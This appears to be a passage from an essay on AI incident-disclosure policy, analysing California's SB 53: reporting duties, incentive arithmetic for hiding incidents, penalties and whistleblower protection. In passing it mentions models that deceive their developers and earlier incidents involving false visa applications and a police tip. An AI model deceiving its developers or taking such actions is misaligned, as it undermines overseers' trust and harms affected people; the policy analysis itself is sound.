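### What a legal duty to disclose changes

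If the law required all 100 developers to report serious incidents, and 95% of each group obeyed, a report would no longer show that a developer was candid. But outsiders would learn much more from silence:

| | No duty to report | A duty that 95% obey |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported, out of 40 | 22 | 38 |
| Chance that a developer that reports is candid | 73% | 50% |
| Chance that a silent developer has had an incident | 23% | 3% |

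Outsiders who mainly want to know how dangerous the models are should welcome this trade-off, because they learn more about what the models have done, though less about the developers' characters. Mandatory trials have a similar effect for medicines.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the leading American attempt to impose disclosure duties on AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets developers design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

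California's SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before releasing a very large model. The report must cover the developer's tests, the catastrophic risks it assessed and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a developer can comply by reporting that there was none. Because the report is tied to the release, staff may rush it to avoid delaying the launch, and the company may already have used the model internally for months. SB 53 partly addresses this earlier use by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public doesn't see them.

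Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The false visa applications and the police tip probably would not have qualified. Singer and colleagues say the state still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

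SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks. An executive's reassurance is therefore no longer entirely cheap talk in California, but the maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $100 million in lost business, a fine of that size would not be enough to make it report.

Fear of being found out could lead a company to report incidents. If a hidden incident would cost a company $500 million when exposed, and reporting it would cost $100 million, a company that cares only about money will hide it when it thinks the chance of exposure is below 20%. Employees can raise that chance. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. If these measures raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%, the company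 would do better to report the incident.

The whistleblower protection is narrower than the much stronger safeguards METR called for. It covers employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It would probably not have protected an OpenAI tester if they had told a regulator in April 2025 that GPT-4o felt slightly off.
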